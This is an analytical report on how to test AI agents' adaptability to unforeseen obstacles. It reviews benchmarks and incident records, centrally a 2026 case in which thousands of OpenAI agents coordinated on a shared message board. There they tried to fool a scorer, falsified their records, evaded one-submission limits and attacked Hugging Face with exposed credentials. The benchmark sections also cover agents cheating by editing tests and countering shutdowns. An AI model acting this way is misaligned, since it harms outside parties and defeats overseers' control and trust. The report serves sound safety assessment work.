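An assessor can't predict from a perfect score on unfamiliar games what an agent will do when a server refuses its login halfway through a job. The direct way to find out is to give the agent realistic work, put obstacles in its way without warning, and record what it does. Several teams have built tests that do part of this. Most of these tests also measure something besides adaptability, such as attentiveness or stamina, so an assessor has to separate out adaptability before applying the scores to the inability argument.

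### What existing tests put in an agent's way

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps. Time keeps passing and messages keep arriving while an agent thinks. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, completing 42% of the 1,120 scenarios on a single try, though it failed those with tight deadlines. These results are for models from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

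*ARE* (2025), the first account of the test, describes adapting to changing conditions as "a critical skill absent from static benchmarks". But the scenarios labelled "adaptability" can be easier than the label suggests. In the published example, a user who is meeting a friend to view a property tells the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. The agent has to notice the friend's reply, but the reply isn't an unanticipated obstacle, because the user has already said what to do about it.

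The "noise" scenarios come closer to testing agents against obstacles they were not told about. Froger and colleagues took 160 existing scenarios and added random tool failures, tools that began to require different inputs, and distractions such as spam. They could reuse the answer key because they score the changes an agent makes on the phone, not the steps it takes. An agent can often get past a random failure by trying again, but a tool that requires new inputs will keep failing until the agent works out what changed. A single score for both doesn't show which of them the agent can handle.

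The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) are closer to office work, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old web portal. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, recover an employee number from an earlier report, react to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about a contradiction in the records. A simulated user provides clarification only if the agent asks for it.

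Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks, the best result when the test came out in June 2026, although it scored 83.5% on a version of the older, shorter OSWorld. Agents forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, and guessed instead of asking. They rarely failed because they couldn't click or write code. They also spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. An agent that adapts poorly could fail in these ways, but so could one that loses track during long tasks. Nobody ran the same tasks with the surprises removed, so we can't tell from the 20.6% score how much each problem contributed.

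In a 2025 study of the length of tasks agents can complete, METR rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the surroundings change during the task and whether a mistake can be impossible to undo. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but they improved at about the same rate on both, which is evidence against the idea that progress is confined to tidy problems. However, the average task had only about three of the 16 factors and none had more than eight, so the study provides little evidence about the messiest work.

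*EscapeBench* (2024) tests the narrower ability to use objects in unusual ways. An agent in a text-based escape room might have to pry something open with a wooden stick. Without hints, language models from late 2024 completed only about 15% of a game on average. *CreativityBench* (2026) argues that such games often test planning more than finding a new use for an object. Either ability could help an agent whose usual tool is missing, though software obstacles seldom depend on the physical properties of objects.

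The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges involve obstacles that would matter more directly in a loss-of-control scenario. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But nobody defended the network, and the test did not penalize the agent for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company.

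| Test | What gets in the way | Who or what responds to the agent | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 | New events, failing tools, distractions | Scripted messages and events | GPT-5 completed 42% |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | New messages, missing and contradictory information | A simulated user, if asked | Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% |
| *EscapeBench* | Puzzles that the usual use of an object doesn't solve | Nobody | 2024 models got through about 15% of a game |
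| The Last Ones | A network's fixed security | Nobody | Claude Mythos Preview completed three of ten attempts |

Since no person changes the defences in any of these tests, they provide evidence about variable steps but much less about opposed ones.

### Persistence without adaptability

An automatic opponent is easier to build. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated online service and told them to keep it available, while an automatic process repeatedly shut parts of it down. Restoring those parts helped only until the process shut them down again. To keep the service running, an agent had to notice that this approach kept failing and find a lasting solution.

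Of the 21 model variants, 18 acted to counter the shutdowns in every run, but 14 of the 21 never found a lasting solution. Mistral Small 3.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini started new copies of the service every time and never solved the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best, solving it in 70% of its runs.

The failures show why evaluators should score persistence, meaning how long an agent keeps trying, separately from adaptability. One Qwen model kept restoring the service the same way after seeing it shrink, so it was persistent but did not adapt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded three copies in 80% of its runs but found a lasting solution in only 20%. It would have ranked among the most alarming models on a count of copies, but among the weaker of the successful models on a test of keeping the service alive.

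Some agents adapted without noticing that they had. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working replacement, took the original service's continuing decline as a sign of failure, and built another replacement that it didn't need. An agent that can't recognise success wastes resources and attracts attention, even if it is good at finding solutions.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in hacking exercises, where agents usually succeeded on their first approach or not at all, because they failed to correct errors or change strategy.

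The shutdown results have several limits. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the earlier edition, lists the same models, so the systems date from mid-2025, although the results came out in February 2026. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests ten runs per model. If so, the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70% and Claude Sonnet 4's 40% could easily be chance. The automatic process also followed a fixed routine, so a method that worked once would keep working. And since the agents were following instructions, the test measured what they could do, not whether they would resist a shutdown on their own initiative.

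The scoring also did not distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that reported the shutdowns to its operator and waited for a decision. Both would have counted as failures, though in many real jobs reporting and waiting would be the best response.

### When the right answer is to stop

Tests with no permitted solution help to isolate an agent's persistence from its ingenuity, because even an ingenious agent cannot complete the task within the limits. They also show what the agent does when it reaches those limits.

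Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made coding tasks impossible by changing the automatic tests to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might require a program to recognise seven as a prime number while a test requires the opposite. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions, which the researchers counted as cheating. Agents cheated by editing the tests or writing code that returned whatever answer was needed to pass a test.

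GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the realistic software tasks with contradictory tests. When agents could instead end the task by submitting a marker that asked for a person to step in, GPT-5's rate fell to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The change was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original, possible tasks fell only slightly, so OpenAI's models weren't using the marker to give up on everything.

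The instructions also affected how often agents cheated. In a set of shorter programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under one that told it to stop if the tests were wrong. Across all the models, allowing several submissions raised the success rate on possible tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. An assessor who looked only at the possible tasks would have seen the higher success rate but missed the increase in cheating.

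*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) created impossible tasks by taking tools away. Its method, FeasiGen, starts with tasks that several models can solve and removes the tools that every successful solution used. This produced 1,036 tasks. Two people checked 283 of them and found that about 95% were impossible with the remaining tools.

Nine models had instructions to decide first whether a task was feasible, and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best, wrongly continuing on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and a small Qwen model did worst, at 73.9%. Models used 2.3 to 5 times as much text when they continued until they failed as when they stopped. Requiring a plan helped a great deal. When one model planned and another carried out the plan, the best pair wrongly continued only 2.6% of the time.

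Agents that completed more tasks were not always better at knowing when to stop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 59.6% of the original tasks, compared with 51.1% for GPT-5.5, but it wrongly continued more than twice as often. Larger Qwen models stopped more reliably than smaller ones, but the largest Llama model stopped less reliably than a smaller one because it kept looking for alternatives.

Looking for alternatives is a mistake only if there are none. FeasiGen gives each agent a fixed set of tools, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with open access might find a substitute for the missing one. So the same habit that lowers an agent's score in their test could raise it in a test of adaptability. To find out whether an agent can tell if an alternative exists, an assessor needs both tasks that have one and tasks that don't, and the agent mustn't know in advance which kind it has.

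A simple calculation shows how persistence can turn a rare mistake into a common one. It follows a model from Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*. Suppose that on each attempt at an impossible task, an agent oversteps its limits with probability e and stops safely with probability g. Otherwise it tries again, up to K times. Its chance of overstepping is

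F = [e / (e + g)] × [1 − (1 − e − g)^K].

If a hypothetical agent oversteps on 1% of attempts and never stops, F over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the agent also has a 4% chance of stopping on each attempt, F falls to about 20%. Its chance of overstepping on any given attempt is the same, but it usually stops before it oversteps. This calculation assumes that both probabilities stay constant, and an unsuccessful search for alternatives might well raise them.

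For the same reason, it is hard to say why GPT-5 cheated less when it could ask for help. It may have stopped before it would have cheated, or having the option may have made it less likely to cheat on any given try. Bouke points out that we can't tell which from the overall rates.

Few tests record enough to answer such questions. Bouke examined 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 87 recorded actions outside the limits or violations of a specification, but only 26 recorded safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 20 did both. Seventy-nine put agents that ran out of budget in the same category as agents that failed. These counts involve some judgement. When a second person classified a sample of 30 evaluations, the two agreed 63% of the time on exactly how each had recorded safe stopping. Still, the gap between 87 and 26 is too large for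 such disagreements to explain.

### Running each task with and without the obstacle

An assessor can avoid many of these problems by giving the agent the same task with and without an obstacle. The procedure has six steps.

1. List the types of obstacle on the route under assessment, such as an expired permission, a missing component or a person who says no.
2. Ask the developer which types appeared in training. Keep some of the others secret, including from the developer.
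3. Prepare three versions of each task: one undisturbed, one with a familiar type of obstacle and one with a held-back type. Have competent people try the versions with obstacles, to check that a permitted solution exists and that the two types are about equally hard.
4. Add some tasks that are impossible within the limits, and give the agent a way to stop and report.
5. Run every version several times from the same starting point, with the same harness and budget.
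6. Record whether the agent recovered, what the recovery cost, how many different approaches it tried, whether it stopped safely, and whether it acted outside its limits.

The last item should include attempts that the safeguards blocked. Bouke cites a study in which agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but succeeded in only 41%. Recording only the successful attempts would have made the agents seem more compliant than they were.

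An agent can run the same task three times with no memory of the earlier runs, as long as the tester clears any notes the agent saved. Repeating the task would be awkward with people, because they would remember it.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks this way (the numbers here are invented). It completes 80 tasks undisturbed, 48 with familiar obstacles and 30 with held-back ones. It retains 48/80 = 60% of its undisturbed performance with familiar obstacles and 30/80 = 37.5% with held-back ones.

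The drop from 80 to 48 shows that obstacles greatly reduce this agent's performance even when it has practised on similar ones. The further drop to 30 suggests that part of its skill depends on practice. This second drop could also appear if the held-back obstacles were harder, which is why the check with people matters. That check is imperfect because an obstacle that is easy for people can be hard for an agent for reasons other than novelty.

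The 30 successes deserve as much attention as the gap. They show that the agent can sometimes get past types of obstacle it wasn't trained on, unless the developer's training records are incomplete. An assessor should also report the original numbers beside the percentages. An agent that completes ten tasks without obstacles and eight with them retains 80% of its performance, even if ten is a small share of the tasks it attempted.

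The table fills in what happened on the other tasks.

| Outcome (invented) | Undisturbed | Familiar obstacle | Held-back obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed within its limits | 80 | 48 | 30 |
| Stopped and reported | 4 | 22 | 15 |
| Ran out of budget | 14 | 24 | 41 |
| Acted outside its limits | 2 | 6 | 14 |

When the agent faced obstacles it had not been told about, it completed 30 tasks, ran out of budget 41 times and stopped only 15 times. Another agent could complete the same number of tasks but stop safely in the remaining 70. Both would score the same for adaptability, but an operator would be right to trust the second agent with more.

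The bottom row matters in a safety case because an agent trying to escape human control wouldn't keep to its operator's limits. An assessor who wants to know what the agent can do should therefore count every obstacle it got past, by any means. If ten of the 14 runs outside the limits reached the goal, the agent got past held-back obstacles in 40 tasks, not 30. The stricter count of 30 is right for deciding whether the agent is fit for work, but it understates what the agent can do.

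### How many tasks are enough

The gap between 48 and 30 could be partly luck. How much depends on whether the agent succeeds on the same tasks in both conditions. Let b be the number of tasks it completes only with the familiar obstacle, c the number it completes only with the held-back one, and n the total. The difference between the two success rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is approximately

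√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If all 30 held-back successes are among the 48 familiar ones, then b = 18 and c = 0. The standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gap is roughly 10 to 26 points. If success in one condition is unrelated to success in the other, b is about 34 and c is about 16. The standard error is about 6.8 points, and the interval is roughly 5 to 31 points. In both cases the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

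Twenty tasks would not be enough if successes were unconnected, because the interval would run from about −12 to 48 points, which includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gap at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 40 tasks if the successes overlap completely and about 120 if they are unconnected. Detecting a 9-point gap would take between about 85 and 480 tasks.

These figures may be too generous because they are calculated as if every task gave new evidence about unfamiliar obstacles. If a tester uses the same two held-back types of obstacle in all 100 tasks, the result is precise for those two types but weak evidence about any others. The inability argument concerns obstacles that nobody has listed, so testing 20 types with five tasks each would be more useful than testing two types with 50 each.

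### How a test can mislead

An obstacle stops being unfamiliar once developers train agents on it. Froger and colleagues designed Gaia2 so that others could also use it for reinforcement learning, and they expect systems trained this way to solve it eventually. The tasks and recorded agent runs from OSWorld 2.0 are also public. A tester who relies on undisclosed obstacles therefore has to replace them after each round of testing, especially if the developer has seen the transcripts.

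FeasiGen shows how leaked material might appear in results. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which agents seemed to have completed a task without the necessary tools. In 91 of them, the agent gave its final answer without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public datasets behind the tasks. That may be true of some, but the number of apparent successes they list for each model equals the total number of times it wrongly continued. At least some of the answers may therefore have been made up rather than remembered, which would call for a different remedy.

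Agents may also recognise that they are in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. An agent that suspects a test might behave more carefully than usual and stop when it should. Or it might assume that the tester has hidden a solution, as testers usually do, and search for much longer than it would in real use. Including runs without obstacles and tasks that are impossible makes it harder for the agent to guess that it is being tested or that a solution exists. The tester can also check the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though the absence of such remarks doesn't prove that the agent was unaware.

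A weak harness can make an adaptable model appear unable to adapt, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. In most of the main results for OSWorld 2.0, agents worked only through the screen, by clicking and typing. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a setup in which an agent can also run commands on the same computer, so it may be able to continue when a window stops responding. In that setup, the same model did the work, played the simulated user and made the scoring decisions that need judgement. If it misunderstood something in the same way in all three roles, the error could go unnoticed, though those scoring decisions account for only about 12% of the total OSWorld 2.0 score.

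Better harnesses don't always raise scores. Letting agents call several tools at once made them faster in Gaia2 but no more successful. In the realistic software tasks of ImpossibleBench, fuller harnesses raised both honest success and cheating. A harness can also make an agent that tried to stop look persistent to anyone who checks only the outcome. Bouke describes a test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task and then tried to give up seven more times, but a misconfigured command kept it going.

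A model that does well on one safety test may not do well on another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four agent-safety tests and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), no more than chance would produce. The four tests covered different risks, so the rankings would not necessarily match, but a company could still choose the test that made its model look best. They also describe robustness as "effectively unbenchmarked" across the 40 benchmarks they reviewed.

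Too few attempts can make a rare success look impossible, which is the most serious error for an inability argument. If the shutdown test did use ten runs per model, a model that failed all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 1% would take about 300 independent runs with no successes. Even then, the limit would apply only to that task, harness and version of the agent.

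## What the incident record shows about blocked agents

Real incidents include things that tests leave out, such as other people's computers, security staff and thousands of agents running at once. But they have no control group, and nobody chose their obstacles to measure anything. For each incident, an assessor can ask what blocked the agents' intended route, what they did next, and whether they had practised anything similar. The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

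### How the attack on Hugging Face began

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The designers estimate that in 30–40% of the target programs, the known flaw can't be used to get the flag. The instructions don't allow the agent to use any other flaw, so these tasks are impossible, though the designers didn't intend that.

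Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8%.

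OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but they all got their software from the same internal service. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible noticed that others were using this service and found a way to leave a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

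Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any exercise. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the exercises, would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to get past this check, although as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI didn't use one.

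### What the agents achieved together

The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Most of this work aimed to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the agents' own records, or interfere with the scoring.

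The agents also found a way around a limit on what each could learn. OpenAI's system shut each agent down after it submitted an answer, so no agent could see how the scorer responded and try again. Some agents with little budget left agreed to risk their submissions on experiments that would send information to the others. One experiment revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Limiting each agent to one attempt is much weaker protection when agents pool their results.

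Working as a group, the agents built easier versions of many target programs. They also developed a way to falsify parts of their records, so that an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. Investigators found such falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined, all of them small tests. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of what the group did alone.

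The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online and shared them on the message board. The next day the same agent found a flaw that gave access to internal data. After another agent confirmed the flaw, hundreds of agents abandoned what they were doing to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator control of one group of connected computers, and downloaded four private collections of code.

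Most of the agents were looking for information about the scorer, not for answers to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it put 97 in this group. These agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold records of other agents' attempts that would reveal how the scoring worked.

The agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that attacking outside systems was not part of its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents held back from a few actions because of ethical doubts. One refused to take part, and another had the access to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but decided not to use it. When an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the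 first complied. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

### What the agents failed to do, and how the attack ended

The agents never managed to replace the real targets with their easier programs. Up to 13 July, the investigators saw no sign that any agent had erased a record of its past actions. The coordinator sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the exercises, but they found none.

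The agents were also uneven at working out what was happening around them. When their environments began to reset without warning, they proposed several explanations too confidently and then found counterexamples. One agent tried to cause a reset and never came back. Within ten minutes, others had noticed and posted a warning on the message board not to repeat the experiment. An agent that hadn't read the warning could easily have made the same mistake, so the board partly made up for what individual agents couldn't work out.

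The attack ended with little resistance from anyone. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know why. Activity had already fallen when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The few reactions to the lockout that the investigators quote are unimpressive. One agent assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another found that an access token had expired and considered making a new one, but also decided to wait. That same day, however, other agents went back to the internal service that hosted the message board and gained administrator access to it. A few quotations aren't enough to judge how well the group would have coped with a determined effort to remove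 it, and nobody made such an effort during those days.

OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July and took its first steps to contain it on 20 July. It had missed earlier chances, and the delay helped the agents without their having to outwit anyone. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June about similar activity by agents in an earlier run, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. It closed the gaps it knew about and restarted the exercises two days later.

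### New responses and practised ones

Many of the agents' responses in July had precedents. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training needed some linked files but had no internet access. It tried to break out through the same kind of shared service and failed. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note asking for it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and write their own.

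OpenAI erased the old messages on 6 July, so the agents that started work that week couldn't have read them. But the research model behind most of the attack was being trained while the earlier message board existed. If using the board helped agents complete tasks, the training would have rewarded it, so a response that was new in May could have become a practised skill by July. OpenAI also says in a summary of the incident that it deliberately lets agents delegate work and communicate in some of its training tasks.

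The table compares the main responses with the nearest thing the agents may have practised.

| Obstacle | Response | Nearest practice |
|---|---|---|
| No permitted solution | Look for a way to fool the scorer | Cheating of this kind is common in training |
| No permitted contact with other agents | Leave messages on a shared service | The message board in May and June, and training tasks that allow communication |
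| Hugging Face's security | Use exposed credentials and look for flaws | Hacking exercises, though some of the flaws were previously unknown |
| Agents mistaken for one another | Sign messages digitally | A standard method in computing, here applied to an improvised message board |
| One submission per agent | Risk some submissions to inform the rest | None reported |

An agent can find a previously unknown flaw by using a practised method. Similarly, when one agent accidentally impersonated another, the agents sensibly adopted digital signatures within about an hour, but they didn't have to invent the method.

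The experiments that put agents' own submissions at risk are the best candidate for a new response. Training usually rewards an agent for its own task, so it is hard to see where agents would have practised giving up their chances to help others. But OpenAI removed some details of how it trained the research model before Wijk and colleagues published their findings, so outsiders can't rule out that the model had practised something similar. The note of 12 May is also a good candidate, because OpenAI describes no earlier message board that the agent could have learned from. The agent's way of asking was unusual, but asking someone else for a missing file is a very familiar idea.

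Persistence also explains much of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI reported that the agents "rarely 'gave up'", even when a task appeared impossible, and that some took greater risks as they used more reasoning effort (quoted in Reece, 2026). On Bouke's reading of one of OpenAI's charts, almost no agents were on the message board at the three lowest of seven effort settings, and about 7% were at the highest. An assessor who tested these models only at low effort might never have seen this behaviour.

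### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work with the agents' private reasoning intact. They estimate that these records cover slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. But the records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them.

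This was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that these analysis agents made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The researchers warn that the summaries may make the attackers look more capable and better coordinated than they were. This matters for judging adaptability because a summary can make an ordinary sequence of attempts look like a plan. The number of agents and the list of systems they reached depend less on interpretation.

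Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model themselves, and they had agreed not to cover OpenAI's safeguards or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their account, but they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, though they acknowledge that some of their editing decisions were affected by thinking about whether a critical account would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

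### Cotra's reading and a more sceptical one

Ajeya Cotra has since given her personal view that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In that earlier cheating, single agents edited tests or looked up answers they weren't supposed to see. She cites the number of agents in the attack, their willingness to help one another at their own expense, the length and ambition of their projects, and their efforts to falsify records.

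She doesn't claim that these agents could have taken over anything. They made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they could easily have done so if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. In late August 2026, she expected that within about six months agents would be able to set up a lasting, hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. Such agents could then weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw in more capable models as the company developed them, while the company handed over more of its work.

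A sceptic can see the attack mainly as evidence that the agents were poorly isolated, which is close to Yann LeCun's view that the people responsible had failed to isolate them. OpenAI calls the attack an unintended by-product of agents trying to solve an evaluation. It had switched off the safeguards it uses for released models, set many tasks that nobody could complete, and given thousands of agents a common service through which they could reach one another and the internet. The agents also worked for days on a check they had only assumed existed, which doesn't suggest a firm grasp of their situation.

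The sceptical reading better explains why the agents got so far, because most of the barriers they met were static and nobody was trying to stop them for most of the attack. Cotra's "halfway" is also hard to test, because there is no agreed scale from cheating on an exercise to taking over a company, and much of her comparison is about what agents were motivated to do. But the sceptical reading doesn't support the inability argument, because it makes safety depend on isolation, as LeCun's view does.

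### Other blocked agents, including some that stopped

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar but smaller incident later that month. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 runs of two hacking exercises. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. Those attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm. According to Bouke, an error in the instructions had led agents in some runs to believe that no solution existed, so an agent can behave this way when it wrongly thinks its task is impossible.

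Several other companies' agents reached real systems during tests, but they responded differently, according to Bouke's summary of the developers' and evaluators' reports. Google's Gemini broke into real systems three times and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued in a test by the same outside evaluator, Irregular. Meta's Muse Spark also reached a real system in an Irregular test, but the published account doesn't make clear whether it stopped.

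During an exercise whose target had expired after 24 hours, an Anthropic research model attacked an unrelated computer, then stopped when it identified the mistake. These cases also include the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, described in the previous section, that repeatedly tried to abandon its task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, also given an impossible task, published a software package on the public internet.

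Gemini and the Anthropic research model had already got into a real system when they stopped, and they stopped because they recognised what they were attacking. An assessor should therefore count these cases as evidence about the models' behaviour, not about whether they could have continued.

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes an incident that people did respond to. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's made about 18,000 posts on a German-language wiki. They had a timed research task and permission to read the web but not to write to it. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. They had chosen, or happened upon, a site with only 20 edits in the previous decade.

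A volunteer moderator with limited powers tried to remove the agents' posts but could not stop them. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) reports that the agents resisted and that their activity lasted about three months. The activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI's staff learned of it, according to collusion.wiki, whose researchers think that OpenAI, which ran the agents, probably intervened. The researchers could see only what the agents posted, not their reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much the agents adapted to the moderator and how much they simply kept posting.

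Agents don't always get past ordinary barriers. According to an October 2026 New York Times report quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The report doesn't explain what information was missing or whether the agents tried to supply it, so the incident is weak evidence of poor adaptability, as are the failed identity checks in RepliBench.

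### Twenty-two incidents compared

Bouke's audit, a single-author preprint, tries to compare such cases consistently. It covers 22 incidents that became public between January 2025 and September 2026 and for which he could find a report from the developer, the evaluator or an official body. In six, the agent could not have completed its task within its limits. In thirteen, agents continued when they could have stopped or asked for help. In twenty, the environment allowed an agent's action to take effect outside its limits, usually because it was open to the internet when it should have been closed.

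His table also shows that agents continued in four of the six incidents with impossible tasks, including the Hugging Face attack. In another, the agent stopped only after it had reached an outside system, and in the last, the agent tried to stop but its harness prevented it. In three other incidents, agents overstepped even though the task was possible, so a blocked route isn't the only cause. In nine more, it is unclear from the reports whether the task was possible.

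These counts can't be read as rates, because the audit leaves out most of the cases in which agents behaved well. When an agent meets an obstacle, stops and writes to its operator, the case is rarely recorded as an incident. The figure of 20 out of 22 is also inflated, because an action that the surroundings had blocked would have been less likely to attract attention. Bouke counts the UK AI Security Institute's case among the 20, presumably because the agents had reached the live internet, although the institute described the attempts as unsuccessful.

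Some of the incidents are also related. Bouke lists the Hugging Face attack separately from agents' unauthorised writing to a shared repository in May, but OpenAI describes the May incident as part of the history of the same problem. The classifications also depend on judgement. When a second person independently classified all 22 incidents, the two classifiers agreed in 77% of cases about whether the agents had stopped, but in only 55% about whether the task was possible. The count of six impossible tasks is therefore less certain than the count of thirteen agents that continued.

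### Attempts and openings

Bouke separates the agent's part in an incident from that of its surroundings with the formula

e = a × b.

Here a is the chance that an agent tries something outside its limits on a given attempt, b is the chance that such an action can take effect in its environment, and e is the chance that both happen. Suppose an agent tries something forbidden on 2% of attempts and half of these actions succeed. Then e = 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, the same rate as in the previous section's example, where an agent that never stopped had about a 63% chance of overstepping within 100 attempts. If the operator closes enough gaps to reduce b to 0.05, e falls to 0.001 and the chance of overstepping within 100 attempts falls to about 10%, although the agent tries just as often.

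Few published results include enough data to calculate both how often agents attempt a forbidden action (a) and how often they succeed when they try (b). In one study that Bouke cites, agents attempted a forbidden action in 23 of 25 runs and carried it out in three. If we count runs rather than individual attempts, a is 92% and b is 3/23, or about 13%, so most of the safety came from the barriers.

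Adaptability raises b in the formula. An agent that copes well with obstacles chooses better attempts, so more of them succeed even though the barriers haven't changed. Bouke grants that b depends on which attempt the agent chooses and that a depends on what the agent sees around it, so each depends on both the agent and its environment. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found working credentials, which raised b for every agent that read the message board. The inability argument amounts to claiming that b is close to zero for a particular agent wherever it goes, even when other agents share what they have learned.

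Incident reports can't confirm that claim, because they mostly describe attempts that succeeded. None of the 22 gives the number of blocked attempts that came before the one it describes.

### Why hard tasks filled the message board

The most striking number in the audit comes from OpenAI's figures for ExploitGym. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 exercises. Of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from these 198. Let D be the number of exercises that the agents discussed. The share of never-solved exercises that came up is then 0.93D/198, and the share of the other 700 is 0.07D/700. Dividing one by the other gives

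(0.93D / 198) / (0.07D / 700) = (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

An exercise that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as one that some model had solved. This ratio doesn't depend on how many exercises the agents discussed, because that number cancels out.

The exact ratio is uncertain, but no plausible correction to the rounding or the number of exercises removes the difference. If OpenAI rounded the 93% to the nearest whole number, the ratio could be from about 44 to 51. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post by abstatisticalconsulting, gives the number of exercises as 869, not 898. The ratio would be 45 if all of the missing 29 had been solved, and 55 if none had been.

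But the ratio describes which exercises agents discussed, not how often they broke out or attacked anyone. Running time may explain part of it, because an agent that solves its exercise in an hour submits the answer and stops, while one that can't solve it keeps running and has days to find the message board. OpenAI's figures don't include the number of attempts at each kind of exercise, so nobody can calculate how much more likely an agent was to misbehave in an attempt at one kind than at another.

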